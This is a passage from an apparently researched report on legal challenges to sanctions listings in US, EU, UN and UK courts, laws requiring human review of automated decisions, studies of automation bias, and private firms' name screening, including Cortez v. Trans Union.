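Courts sometimes rule against the government. Gordon describes a win for the phone maker Xiaomi, which the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company because of technology that is common in consumer electronics. In May 2026 a judge ruled for the family of Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur whom the United States had sanctioned after she criticized Israel. The Treasury then removed her from the list, according to the Washington Examiner's *US removes sanctions on UN official Francesca Albanese over Israel criticism* (2026). The ruling rested on free speech and the limits of the president's powers, so it is little help to someone who says that OFAC got the facts wrong.

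Gordon reports that even when a petitioner defeats OFAC's reasons for a listing, OFAC can relist them at once on new grounds, without warning, and that courts have told people in that position to start a new petition.

### *Al Haramain*

Most listed people are foreigners without substantial ties to the United States, and courts have generally held that they have no constitutional right to due process. An Islamic charity in Oregon did have that right, and its case led to the most detailed American ruling on what OFAC must tell those it sanctions, the Ninth Circuit's *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012).

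In February 2004 OFAC froze the charity's assets while it investigated, and gave no reasons. The only item it specifically requested was a copy of a Koran that the charity had distributed. The charity therefore guessed that OFAC might be concerned about its Korans or about a donation of more than $150,000 for Chechnya, and only the second guess was right. A press release that September announced the listing and mentioned Chechen fighters. OFAC did not give the charity all of its grounds until February 2008, four years after the freeze.

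The court applied the *Mathews* factors. It accepted that OFAC could rely on classified evidence, and the charity did not object to the lack of warning before the freeze. But the court held that OFAC owed the charity a prompt statement of reasons after the freeze. OFAC also had to consider ways to make the secrecy less unfair, such as an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. OFAC objected that this would be too much work, but the court replied that a short summary would take little effort and that few listed people were entitled to one.

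The charity still lost because it had to show that proper notice could plausibly have changed the result, and the judges, who had read the classified file, were confident that it would not have. People who have not seen the evidence will usually find it hard to show that notice could have made a difference.

One of OFAC's three grounds failed because the founder who supposedly controlled the charity had resigned 11 months before the freeze. Another ground was that a board member, Soliman Al-Buthe, was on the list. OFAC had listed him on the same day as the charity without explaining why, and he said he had assumed it was because of the charity. The court held that the charity could not challenge someone else's listing. A company caught by the 50 percent rule is in a similar position, because it is blocked on the basis of its owners' listings.

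The decision binds federal courts in the western states. In Washington, D.C., where many sanctions cases are heard, the appeals court requires OFAC to disclose only the unclassified part of its file. Nabizada asked for a fuller summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance, and the judge refused both.

### The portal and the clean-up

On June 29, 2026, OFAC opened an online Reconsideration Portal. It collects identity documents, recent addresses, arguments and evidence at the start, to avoid the rounds of questionnaires that used to delay petitions. In its launch notice, OFAC (2026) promises quicker processing but sets no deadline. Petitioners can request the courtesy document through the portal, but that document is still only a list of sources.

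Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026) reports that, under OFAC's new guidance, offers to change do not replace proof that circumstances have changed, and work best alongside evidence that the conduct has stopped. This suits people who did what OFAC alleges, but someone who never did it cannot show that they have stopped. They have to dispute the basis for the listing, an argument that Gordon says almost never succeeds.

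OFAC also began removing old entries on its own initiative. It removed 76 in May 2026, as the US Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* explains, and another 84 on July 27. Many were for dead people, defunct companies or scrapped ships. Some were for people listed more than 10 or 20 years earlier and had too little identifying information to screen against. In July OFAC also added details such as birth dates to 22 entries and merged 18 sets of duplicates, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*.

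These removals help people who merely share a listed person's name, because a bank cannot use a birth date to clear them if the entry has none. They cannot petition OFAC for removal themselves because they are not on the list. So far the two rounds have removed only 160 entries, while OFAC added more than 3,000 in 2024 alone.

### *Kadi* and the European Union

The EU's standard comes from two cases brought by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN put him on its terrorism list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets because its members have to carry out UN sanctions. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that he was still entitled to reasons, a hearing and real judicial review. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) describes how the court gave the EU three months to correct the procedure. The EU sent him a summary of the UN's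 reasons and kept him on the list, and he sued again.

In 2013 the court explained what EU judges must check:

- The authority has to give specific reasons, and prove them if the person disputes them. The person does not have to prove a negative.
- If security prevents the authority from showing evidence to the person, the judges can examine it and decide whether the secrecy is justified. A summary may be enough.
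- If the authority keeps evidence from the court too, the judges decide without it.
- At least one reason that would justify the listing by itself must have a sufficiently solid factual basis.

Kadi had answered the accusations in detail, and the EU court accepted none of them. The UN had already removed him from its list in 2012, on its Ombudsperson's recommendation. Yet a federal judge in Washington upheld OFAC's listing of him the same year. OFAC may have had evidence that the EU lacked, but the courts also asked different questions. The American judge asked whether OFAC had reasonably rejected Kadi's account, while the EU court asked whether the accusations had been proved.

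The General Court received 105 new challenges to EU sanctions in 2025, up from 63 in 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Of the 2025 cases, 84 concerned measures connected with Russia's war against Ukraine. Chachko counted dozens of annulments among hundreds of EU sanctions cases by 2019, but there seems to be no published annulment rate for the Russia cases. Results in individual cases vary. *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia* (Pingen, 2025) reports that the court dismissed the first two actions by the billionaire Roman Abramovich and, in June 2025, one by Alfa-Bank, a large Russian bank.

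Dmitry Pumpyanskiy, whose wife's case showed how an error can affect a relative, lost his first challenge and then won three. The Council first listed him as an influential businessman. The third annulment, in September 2025, concerned a different ground, that he gave the Russian government material or financial support. The judges ruled that the posts he had held a year earlier were not enough to show this, according to Euronews (2025). His lawyers warned that relisting him on essentially the same record would undermine judicial oversight.

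A listing can also end before the judges rule on it. The Russia list is renewed every six months, which has forced some relatives to sue again. In October 2025 the court annulled Galina Pumpyanskaya's listing for a period that had ended a month before (Agence Europe, *General Court annuls certain EU sanctions against Galina Pumpyanskaya*). In April 2026 Viktor Chevtsov won annulment of his 2024 and 2025 Belarus listings, but the Council had listed him again that February, and his case did not cover the new listing (Lester, 2026, *EU General Court annuls Viktor Chevtsov’s previous 2024 and 2025 Belarus listings*). People can amend a pending case to include a renewal instead of starting again, but this does not prevent further renewals.

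### The United Nations

The Security Council put the first individuals on its lists in 2000 without any procedure for removing them. From 2002 a listed person could ask their own government to take up the case, but the government could refuse. In 2006 the Council set up a Focal Point, an office that forwarded requests to the committee in charge without judging them. After Kadi's first victory, some feared that European states would stop applying UN sanctions, and in 2009 the Council created the Ombudsperson for the terrorism list that now covers ISIL and Al-Qaida.

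A request goes through these steps:

1. The listed person writes directly to the Ombudsperson.
2. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments and UN experts, normally for about four months.
3. For about two months, the Ombudsperson puts the case to the person and collects their answers.
4. The Ombudsperson sends the sanctions committee a report with a recommendation.
5. If the recommendation is to delist, the name comes off unless all 15 members of the committee agree to keep it.

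The members have never overturned one of the Ombudsperson's recommendations, and most completed requests have ended in removal from the list. The Ombudsperson considers whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis now, so a person can succeed even if the original decision was sound. But the process depends on governments sharing what they know, and the person may never see confidential material.

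Biersteker and van den Herik counted 50 court challenges to UN listings that ended between 2000 and 2023. None of the 13 that ended in 2018 or later involved the terrorism list. They take this as a sign that the Ombudsperson works. Another reason may be that some courts will not hear such a case until the listed person has gone to the Ombudsperson.

Of the 879 people and organizations on UN lists in 2025, 536 had no access to the Ombudsperson because they were on lists for conflicts, such as those in Libya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or for nuclear programs, such as North Korea's. The Council limited the office to the terrorism list because most of the lawsuits concerned that list and because removals from other lists might complicate peace negotiations. The Council loses leverage in negotiations if an independent official can remove names, but that doesn't justify keeping someone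 listed by mistake.

In July 2024 the Council strengthened the Focal Point, which handles the other lists. The official in charge is now supposed to gather information, discuss it with the listed person and write a report, much as the Ombudsperson does, but may not make a recommendation. When Biersteker and van den Herik wrote their article, nobody had been appointed to the post, largely because the Council's permanent members disagreed. Biersteker and van den Herik suggest structuring the reports so that a reader can see which conclusion the evidence supports, and having the committee decide every case. They also worry that the weaker procedure will become the norm and that the Ombudsperson's role will eventually be reduced to match it.

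Youssef Nada's case shows how a listing could restrict a person's life when no court would examine it. He lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave surrounded by Switzerland, and the Swiss travel ban based on his UN listing largely confined him there. Swiss investigators dropped their case against him in 2005 for lack of evidence, but Switzerland did not tell the UN committee until 2009, the year the committee removed him from its list. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated his rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy, because its courts had considered themselves bound by the UN listing. In *Al-Dulimi* (2016), which concerned the UN's Iraq list, the same court held that national judges must be able to obtain enough information, in confidence if necessary, to check that a listing is not arbitrary.

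### *Shvidler* and the yacht *Phi*

A listing can be factually correct and still do more harm than its purpose justifies. The UK Supreme Court considered this problem in two cases in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). In March 2022, the government froze all the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen and business associate of Abramovich. The other case concerned the *Phi*, a yacht owned by Dalston Projects that the government had detained in London. Its ultimate owner, a Russian businessman named Naumenko, had no known political role.

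British courts decide whether a sanctions listing is proportionate by asking whether its aim is important enough, whether the listing is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the listing strikes a fair balance between the listed person's interests and the public's.

The majority ruled in the government's favor. Resisting Russian aggression was clearly important enough to justify sanctions, and the government only had to show that each measure made some plausible contribution. Detaining the yacht kept charter income out of Russia and might make its owner unhappy with the regime. Freezing Shvidler's assets sent a signal to him and others close to the Russian elite. The judges accepted that the effect on his family was drastic, but they thought that sanctions often have to be severe and open-ended to work, and that he could apply for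 licenses to meet basic needs. They gave ministers wide latitude on foreign policy but assessed for themselves whether the measures were proportionate.

Lord Leggatt agreed about the yacht but dissented on Shvidler. He thought the government's case "so inadequate and lacking in credibility" that it had shown no rational connection between the freeze and its aim. He objected that a British citizen would need permission to spend his own money on food anywhere in the world. He also thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the government's view that it has struck a fair balance.

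Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) argues that it is unfair to say the majority simply adopted the government's view, because the majority gave that view weight without doing so. Lord Leggatt's point about the rational connection is harder to answer. If sending a signal is enough to establish that connection, a government could justify freezing the assets of almost any wealthy person with ties to the Russian elite.

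### If software chose the name

None of these rulings concerned a listing that software had proposed or researched, so what follows is inference from their reasoning.

The courts examine the evidence for a listing and pay little attention to how officials first noticed the person. OFAC or the Council could probably use a model to pick out suspicious shipping companies, as long as staff then found evidence against each one. If the model mostly picked companies whose owners had Arabic names, a judge reviewing one well-documented listing might never find out.

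A listing based only on an AI system's score should fail in the EU, where the Council would have to prove the facts that produced the score. It might fail in the United States too. Gordon describes a ruling in favor of Luokong, a Chinese company, that the mere potential to meet the listing criteria is not substantial evidence of meeting them. A prediction that a company will probably deal with a sanctioned one seems to be much the same as evidence of potential. But if OFAC added a few documents that supported the prediction, US courts would probably uphold the listing because their standard of review is deferential.

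Software that gathers the evidence poses a different problem, because both American and EU courts can uphold a listing on one good reason out of several. Suppose that a false accusation has a 10 percent chance of looking well founded to a judge. If the authority makes one false accusation, the listing has a 10 percent chance of surviving. If software turns up ten, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is

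1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

or 65 percent. The accusations may also come from the same false news story, and the EU court has already treated a newspaper's repetition of another outlet's report as extra support. A judge could reduce this risk by making the authority name the reasons it would rely on alone, and trace each document to its original source.

A listing based on a source that a language model invented is easier to challenge under *Kadi*, which places the burden of proof on the EU authority. The Council would have to produce the source and could not. In the United States, the invented source might appear in a classified memorandum that only the judge reads. An unclassified summary of the kind *Al Haramain* requires would give the listed person a chance to point out that a meeting or payment it describes never happened.

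The *Shvidler* majority's test would do little to limit software that ranked thousands of wealthy people by their ties to Russia, because freezing any one person's assets might plausibly contribute to the aims of the sanctions. A judge would still have to consider the individual when deciding whether the freeze struck a fair balance, but only after the assets were frozen and only if the person could afford to sue.

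## Which laws require human review, and whether it works

Judges usually review a listing or a block long after it takes effect. Several laws therefore require an employee to check the software's result earlier, or let the person affected ask for a check. This protects people only if the reviewer is able and willing to overrule the software, and experiments suggest that many reviewers follow it even when it is wrong.

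### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It covers simple data matching as well as machine learning. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorizes it. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud and tax evasion as areas where a law might do so. In all three cases the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

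Because the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could avoid it by having someone else make the final decision, even if that person always follows the software. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender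 would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The same reasoning would apply to a firm that sells fraud scores to banks. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding that low scores almost always led to a refusal. The court set no percentage, so it is unclear what would happen if banks refused 60 percent of low scorers. To apply the test, a regulator would need to know how often staff depart from the software's result. HMRC's first rollout, in which staff suspended payment in every inquiry, looks likely to meet it, although CJEU rulings from 2023 do not bind British courts.

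In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers whom its software flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. Uber said these suspensions were usually brief and that a person reviewed any permanent removal, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The Dutch authority said a computer had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings, which Uber denies. Uber plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. An appeal ruling on the brief suspensions could matter to banks, which also say that most of their payment holds are short.

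### Passenger data

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly gives people a right to human intervention after the decision. In the EU's system for screening air passengers, a person must check every match before the police can act on it. The CJEU set out what that check involves in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

The court let the national units go on comparing bookings with police databases and preset criteria, but set several limits:

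- The unit may use only databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have issued alerts about.
- The criteria must not discriminate, even indirectly, and must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt.
- The unit must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives.
- An employee must examine every match, following clear and objective written rules, and the unit must keep records of these checks.
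- The unit may pass a match to the police only if the check leaves a reasonable suspicion. If the software and the employee disagree, the authorities must prefer the employee's result.
- A passenger who goes to court must be able to see the grounds, the evidence and the criteria, except where state security is at stake.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the employee cannot check the match properly and the passenger cannot challenge it. The ban may not cover a model frozen after training, since it does not change its own criteria, but the court's reasoning would still count against such a model if nobody could explain why it flagged someone.

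In 2018 and 2019 the employees rejected at least five out of every six people the software had identified, so the precision of the automated step was at most about 17 percent. The court said that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, a commentary from a network of digital rights groups, argues that this error rate should have been enough to show the software was unsuitable.

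A rejected match probably does a passenger little harm if the unit clears it before the flight lands, so the error rate alone does not measure the harm to passengers. The court's figures show that employees often disagreed with the software, but not how many of the people they passed to the police were innocent.

### Anti-money-laundering decisions from July 2027

The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, applies from July 10, 2027. Under Article 76(5), banks and other firms it covers may make decisions using automated processes or AI on three conditions:

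1. The system uses only data the firm collected while checking and monitoring its customers.
2. Certain decisions are "subject to meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
3. The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspected money laundering.

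Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, explains that these rules add to the GDPR and do not replace it. They go further than the GDPR by requiring human involvement even if the customer never asks for it.

The list does not clearly cover a bank's hold on a payment from an existing customer's account, because an occasional transaction is one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the firm. That customer may have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and show that the hold affected them significantly.

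The exception for suspicion reports is a larger problem. Article 73 forbids firms to tell customers that they have made such a report or are assessing whether to make one. The ban keeps launderers from moving their money before the police arrive, but an innocent customer whose account the bank closes after a false alert may get an explanation that omits the real reason.

The second condition covers acceptances as well as refusals. Read literally, it requires a person to be involved each time a bank uses software to open an ordinary account, although the harm to customers comes from wrongful refusals. Banks that followed this reading would spread their reviewers' time over many applications that raise no concern.

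Another article of the regulation would make it harder for errors to spread between banks. Banks that share information in a partnership may pass on AI output only if a person has adequately overseen the process. A bank that receives the information must assess it before acting on it. If the bank uses the information to refuse or drop a customer, it must record that the information came from the partnership. That record would help the bank find and correct the decision if the original suspicion proved false.

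### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the act lists the uses that count, among them:

- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them;
- police systems that assess the risk that someone will offend, or that profile people during an investigation;
- systems that border and immigration authorities use to assess the risk a traveler poses, or to help examine visa and asylum applications.

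The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The developer must also design it to keep them aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Organizations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A separate provision bans AI that predicts solely from profiling whether someone will commit a crime, unless it only supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts.

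The exemption for detecting financial fraud that De Bellis noted is in the entry on credit scoring. The entry on benefits has none, so a system that stops or reclaims benefits over suspected fraud arguably stays on the list. Under the preamble, tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement when they use AI in administrative proceedings. Neither do financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive banks' suspicion reports, when they analyze information under anti-money-laundering law. A bank's own software for monitoring transactions is not on the list, and the act does not cover systems used only for national security.

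The act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt, MiDAS and HMRC's matching of airline records would probably all have fallen outside it, although the GDPR would cover similar systems in EU countries.

The European Union's high-risk rules are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules were due to start applying to Annex III uses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

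| System | Present start date |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including benefits, policing and borders | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A bank can therefore keep using an old credit-scoring model indefinitely without meeting the new rules, as long as the model is not redesigned. The amendments also relaxed the duty to train staff. Organizations must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Employees who do not know how the software goes wrong are less likely to notice its errors when they review its decisions.

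### Britain and the United States

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Organizations such as HMRC or a bank no longer need a special exception to make significant automated decisions. They can rely on most of the usual legal grounds, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

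The new act is clearer about employees who merely approve the software's result. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and organizations must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can define the phrase further. Police can omit the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

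The US government's main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. It presumes that benefit decisions and many law enforcement uses qualify. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects, train their operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

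An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and people who lose a benefit cannot sue to enforce the memorandum. It does not cover AI in national security systems, which probably exempts much of the software behind the terrorist watchlist and any AI that helps analysts prepare classified cases for sanctions. It also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered the database search that produced the student-record hits.

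Other countries have general rules for administrative decisions. According to De Bellis, Chinese law forbids authorities from making burdensome decisions by technology alone, and Italy's highest administrative court requires human input that can check, validate or refute an automated decision.

### What the laws leave out

| Rule | Covers simple data matching? | When a person must be involved | Main gaps |
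|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Usually when the person asks | Software that assists a human decision |
| EU passenger-data rules | Yes | Before the police act on a match | Other kinds of screening |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 | Yes | For each listed customer decision | Suspicion reports, and probably payments by existing customers |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No | While the system is in use | Financial fraud detection, anti-money-laundering analysis, national security |
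| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | When the person asks | Police and security exceptions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | While the system is in use, and on appeal | National security systems, waivers, private firms |

The laws are weakest when software assists a person who makes the final decision, as most screening software does. Palmiotto (2024) finds in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that legal definitions do not fit migration and asylum systems that help officials but do not replace them. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap when the decision-maker nearly always follows the score. If an official sometimes departs from it, the person affected may have no right under Article 22, even though the software started the case and shaped what the official saw.

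### Do reviewers notice when software is wrong?

The experiments mostly come from fields other than sanctions or fraud. Some of the clearest numbers are in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). The study had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

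| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists graded more than half of the scans wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. They made these errors even though they had the right evidence, the scan itself, in front of them each time.

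*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gave 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany hiring and lending decisions to make with an AI system's advice. They followed advice from a system that discriminated as readily as advice from one designed to be fair. Each reviewer saw only a few cases, and this kind of bias is hard to see without comparing many. Someone reviewing individual screening alerts, or a judge reviewing a single listing, is therefore unlikely to notice it.

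*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, whereas some other studies find that people trust machines too much. The paper reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this bias, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. The results are only mildly reassuring, because a reviewer who defers equally to software and to colleagues still lets errors through.

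Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task than the software, and to do harm when the software was better. This supports human review of ordinary name matching, where nearly all alerts are wrong and a person with a birth date can see why. It gives less support for reviewing a more accurate system, because the reviewer may overrule the system when it is right.

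The best evidence from actual workplaces is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020). A child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania gave its staff a risk score for each family, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family.

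From 2014, software in Polish job centers sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the group but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015). AlgorithmWatch, a research group, later reported that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the software was objective.

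### When review changed the outcome

Four conditions seem to matter most:

- Reviewers need information that the software did not use. In HMRC's pilot, the payroll check cleared people before any payment stopped, but the first rollout left it until afterward. Reviewers also have to know what to look for. DHS staff discarded most of the student-record hits because they were checking identities, but they let dismissed charges through.
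- They need time to use the information. The Polish clerks gave lack of time as a reason for leaving the software's choice alone.
- They need the authority to overrule the software. The hotline staff could do so with a supervisor's approval, and supervisors evidently gave it often enough to make a difference.
- Clearing someone must not cost the reviewer more than confirming the alert. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect.

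Sanctions analysts have a stronger reason to confirm an alert than to clear it, because a missed match can lead to a penalty for the bank and dismissal for the analyst. Banks could offset this by checking samples of both confirmed and cleared alerts and counting unjustified escalations as mistakes too.

Changing the order in which reviewers see information can also help. In two experiments by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before forming their own judgment. An agency could therefore have reviewers read the file before seeing the software's score, although an alert already tells them that the software suspects someone.

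### How much time is left for judgment

Suppose an analyst has seven hours a day, or 420 minutes, for reviewing alerts. Opening the two records, comparing them and writing up the result takes five minutes, whatever the decision. If the analyst gets *A* alerts a day, the time left to think about each one is

420 / *A* − 5 minutes

| Alerts per day | Minutes per alert | Minutes left for judgment |
|---|---|---|
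| 28 | 15 | 10 |
| 40 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 60 | 7 | 2 |
| 84 | 5 | 0 |

At 28 alerts a day, the analyst could phone a customer to ask for a birth date. At 60, the analyst would barely have time to reread the list entry. At 84, the analyst would have no time to question the software, though the bank could truthfully say that a person reviewed every alert.

By the same arithmetic, proper review can be affordable. HMRC opened more than 5,000 inquiries in one week of October 2025. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 830 hours, or a week's work for 24 people at 35 hours each. The cost would have been small compared with the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved, although HMRC would have had to find or train staff who could read payroll records.

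Software can also give reviewers more time if it clears the easy cases first. If nearly all of the analyst's 60 daily alerts are false, a fixed date check that worked as well as the one in Huyut's experiment would leave about 11, and the analyst would have 33 minutes to judge each one. But the bank could employ fewer analysts and keep each at 60 alerts a day, and none of these laws limits how many alerts one person may review.

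## When the screener is a private company

A bank that gives each analyst 84 alerts a day to review does not violate the US Constitution, because the due process clauses bind governments, not companies. But the government writes the sanctions list and punishes firms that miss a match, so customers have argued that a firm screening against the list is acting for the state.

### Why courts treat the firm's decision as private

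American courts ask whether there is a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the act the customer is challenging. The Second Circuit used this test in *Piña v. Bank of Am. Corp* (2026) to reject a self-represented man's due process claim against Bank of America.

Heavy regulation is not enough to make a private firm's decision the state's. The Supreme Court stated that rule in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), as quoted in an appeals opinion on FindLaw. State permission is not enough either. Pennsylvania let insurers withhold payment for disputed medical treatment until an independent reviewer had looked at it. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Company v. Sullivan* (1999), the Court held, in an opinion by Chief Justice Rehnquist, that the insurers were still private actors.

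Sanctions law is harder to fit into this pattern because it requires firms to act. The government requires a bank to freeze the account of a person OFAC has listed, and that person can sue OFAC. No law requires the bank to freeze a namesake's account, though the namesake can argue that the penalties for sanctions violations leave the bank little choice. That argument became weaker in September 2026, when OFAC stopped confirming matches and left the judgment to firms.

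### What a wrong refusal costs the firm

In 2010, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the penalties for dealing with a listed person, some willful violations carried fines of up to $10 million or 30 years in prison. By contrast, a firm that wrongly turns a customer away usually loses only that customer's business.

Mohammad Farshad Abdollah Nia, an Iranian living in California, sued Bank of America. The bank had asked him for proof that he lived in the United States. According to the appeals opinion on FindLaw, he resubmitted an immigration form, assumed the bank's letter rejecting it was a mistake, and ignored the letter. The bank restricted his account on October 1, 2019, and closed it 20 days later.

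Legal Newsline reports that the bank had mixed up permanent and temporary status when reading one of his documents. He lost most of his case anyway. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions statute, protects firms from liability for what they do in good faith to comply. The trial judge held that this protection defeated his discrimination claims because a mistake alone was not bad faith (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). An appeals panel refused to revive the case.

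Abdi, writing for an Iranian American advocacy group, says the lawsuit revealed that the bank had closed about 15,000 accounts held by Iranians and Iranian Americans, but he doesn't say how many of the closures were mistakes. IEEPA's shield does not stop OFAC from penalizing a bank that misses a real match, so the bank is safer closing a doubtful account than keeping it.

Secrecy rules make refusals harder to contest. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government may not tell the people involved, and they cannot sue it over the report. The disclosure ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts, so a bank can still ask a customer where a payment came from. But staff who worry about breaking the rule may find it safer to say nothing.

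### *Cortez v. Trans Union*

Credit bureaus are an exception because a federal statute holds them responsible for inaccurate reports. In March 2005 Sandra Cortez, who was born in Chicago in 1944, went to a Colorado dealership to buy a car. She had already checked her credit report, which showed a score of about 760 and nothing alarming. The dealer's copy, from the same credit bureau, TransUnion, had eight alerts that her name matched one on OFAC's list. The listed woman was Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971.

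In *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC*, Chief Judge McKee (2010) describes how the dealership's finance manager asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad and told her he would have to check with the FBI. She had arrived at about one o'clock and was still there at five. That evening the dealership decided she was probably not the listed person and let her have the car.

TransUnion sold the alerts as an add-on to its credit reports. An outside vendor's software used simple data matching to compare names with OFAC's list. TransUnion sent the vendor only the customer's name, though its own file had Cortez's birth date and middle name. The copies of credit reports it gave consumers never included the alerts.

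Cortez complained four times. TransUnion's staff told her there were no alerts on her report. The company also sent a form letter saying it would treat her request as frivolous unless she gave an account number, which a sanctions alert doesn't have. In May 2005 it wrote that the disputed information did not appear on her report, but when the dealer pulled the report again in June, it still had four OFAC entries. So did the copy a landlord obtained a year later. TransUnion had a policy of never investigating disputes about these alerts.

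She sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", to show people everything in their files, and to investigate disputes. The Third Circuit rejected TransUnion's main defenses:

- TransUnion argued that the alert was not part of a credit report, since dealers had agreed to use it only to comply with federal law. The court thought nothing could matter more to a person's eligibility for credit than whether lending to her was legal.
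- It argued that "match" meant "possible match". The jury could reasonably conclude that the alert identified Cortez as the listed person.
- It argued that the vendor held the data, so the alert was not in her file. The court would not let a bureau escape the law by storing information elsewhere.
- It argued that an investigation would have been pointless because it could not change OFAC's list. Cortez had only asked it to stop linking her to the list.

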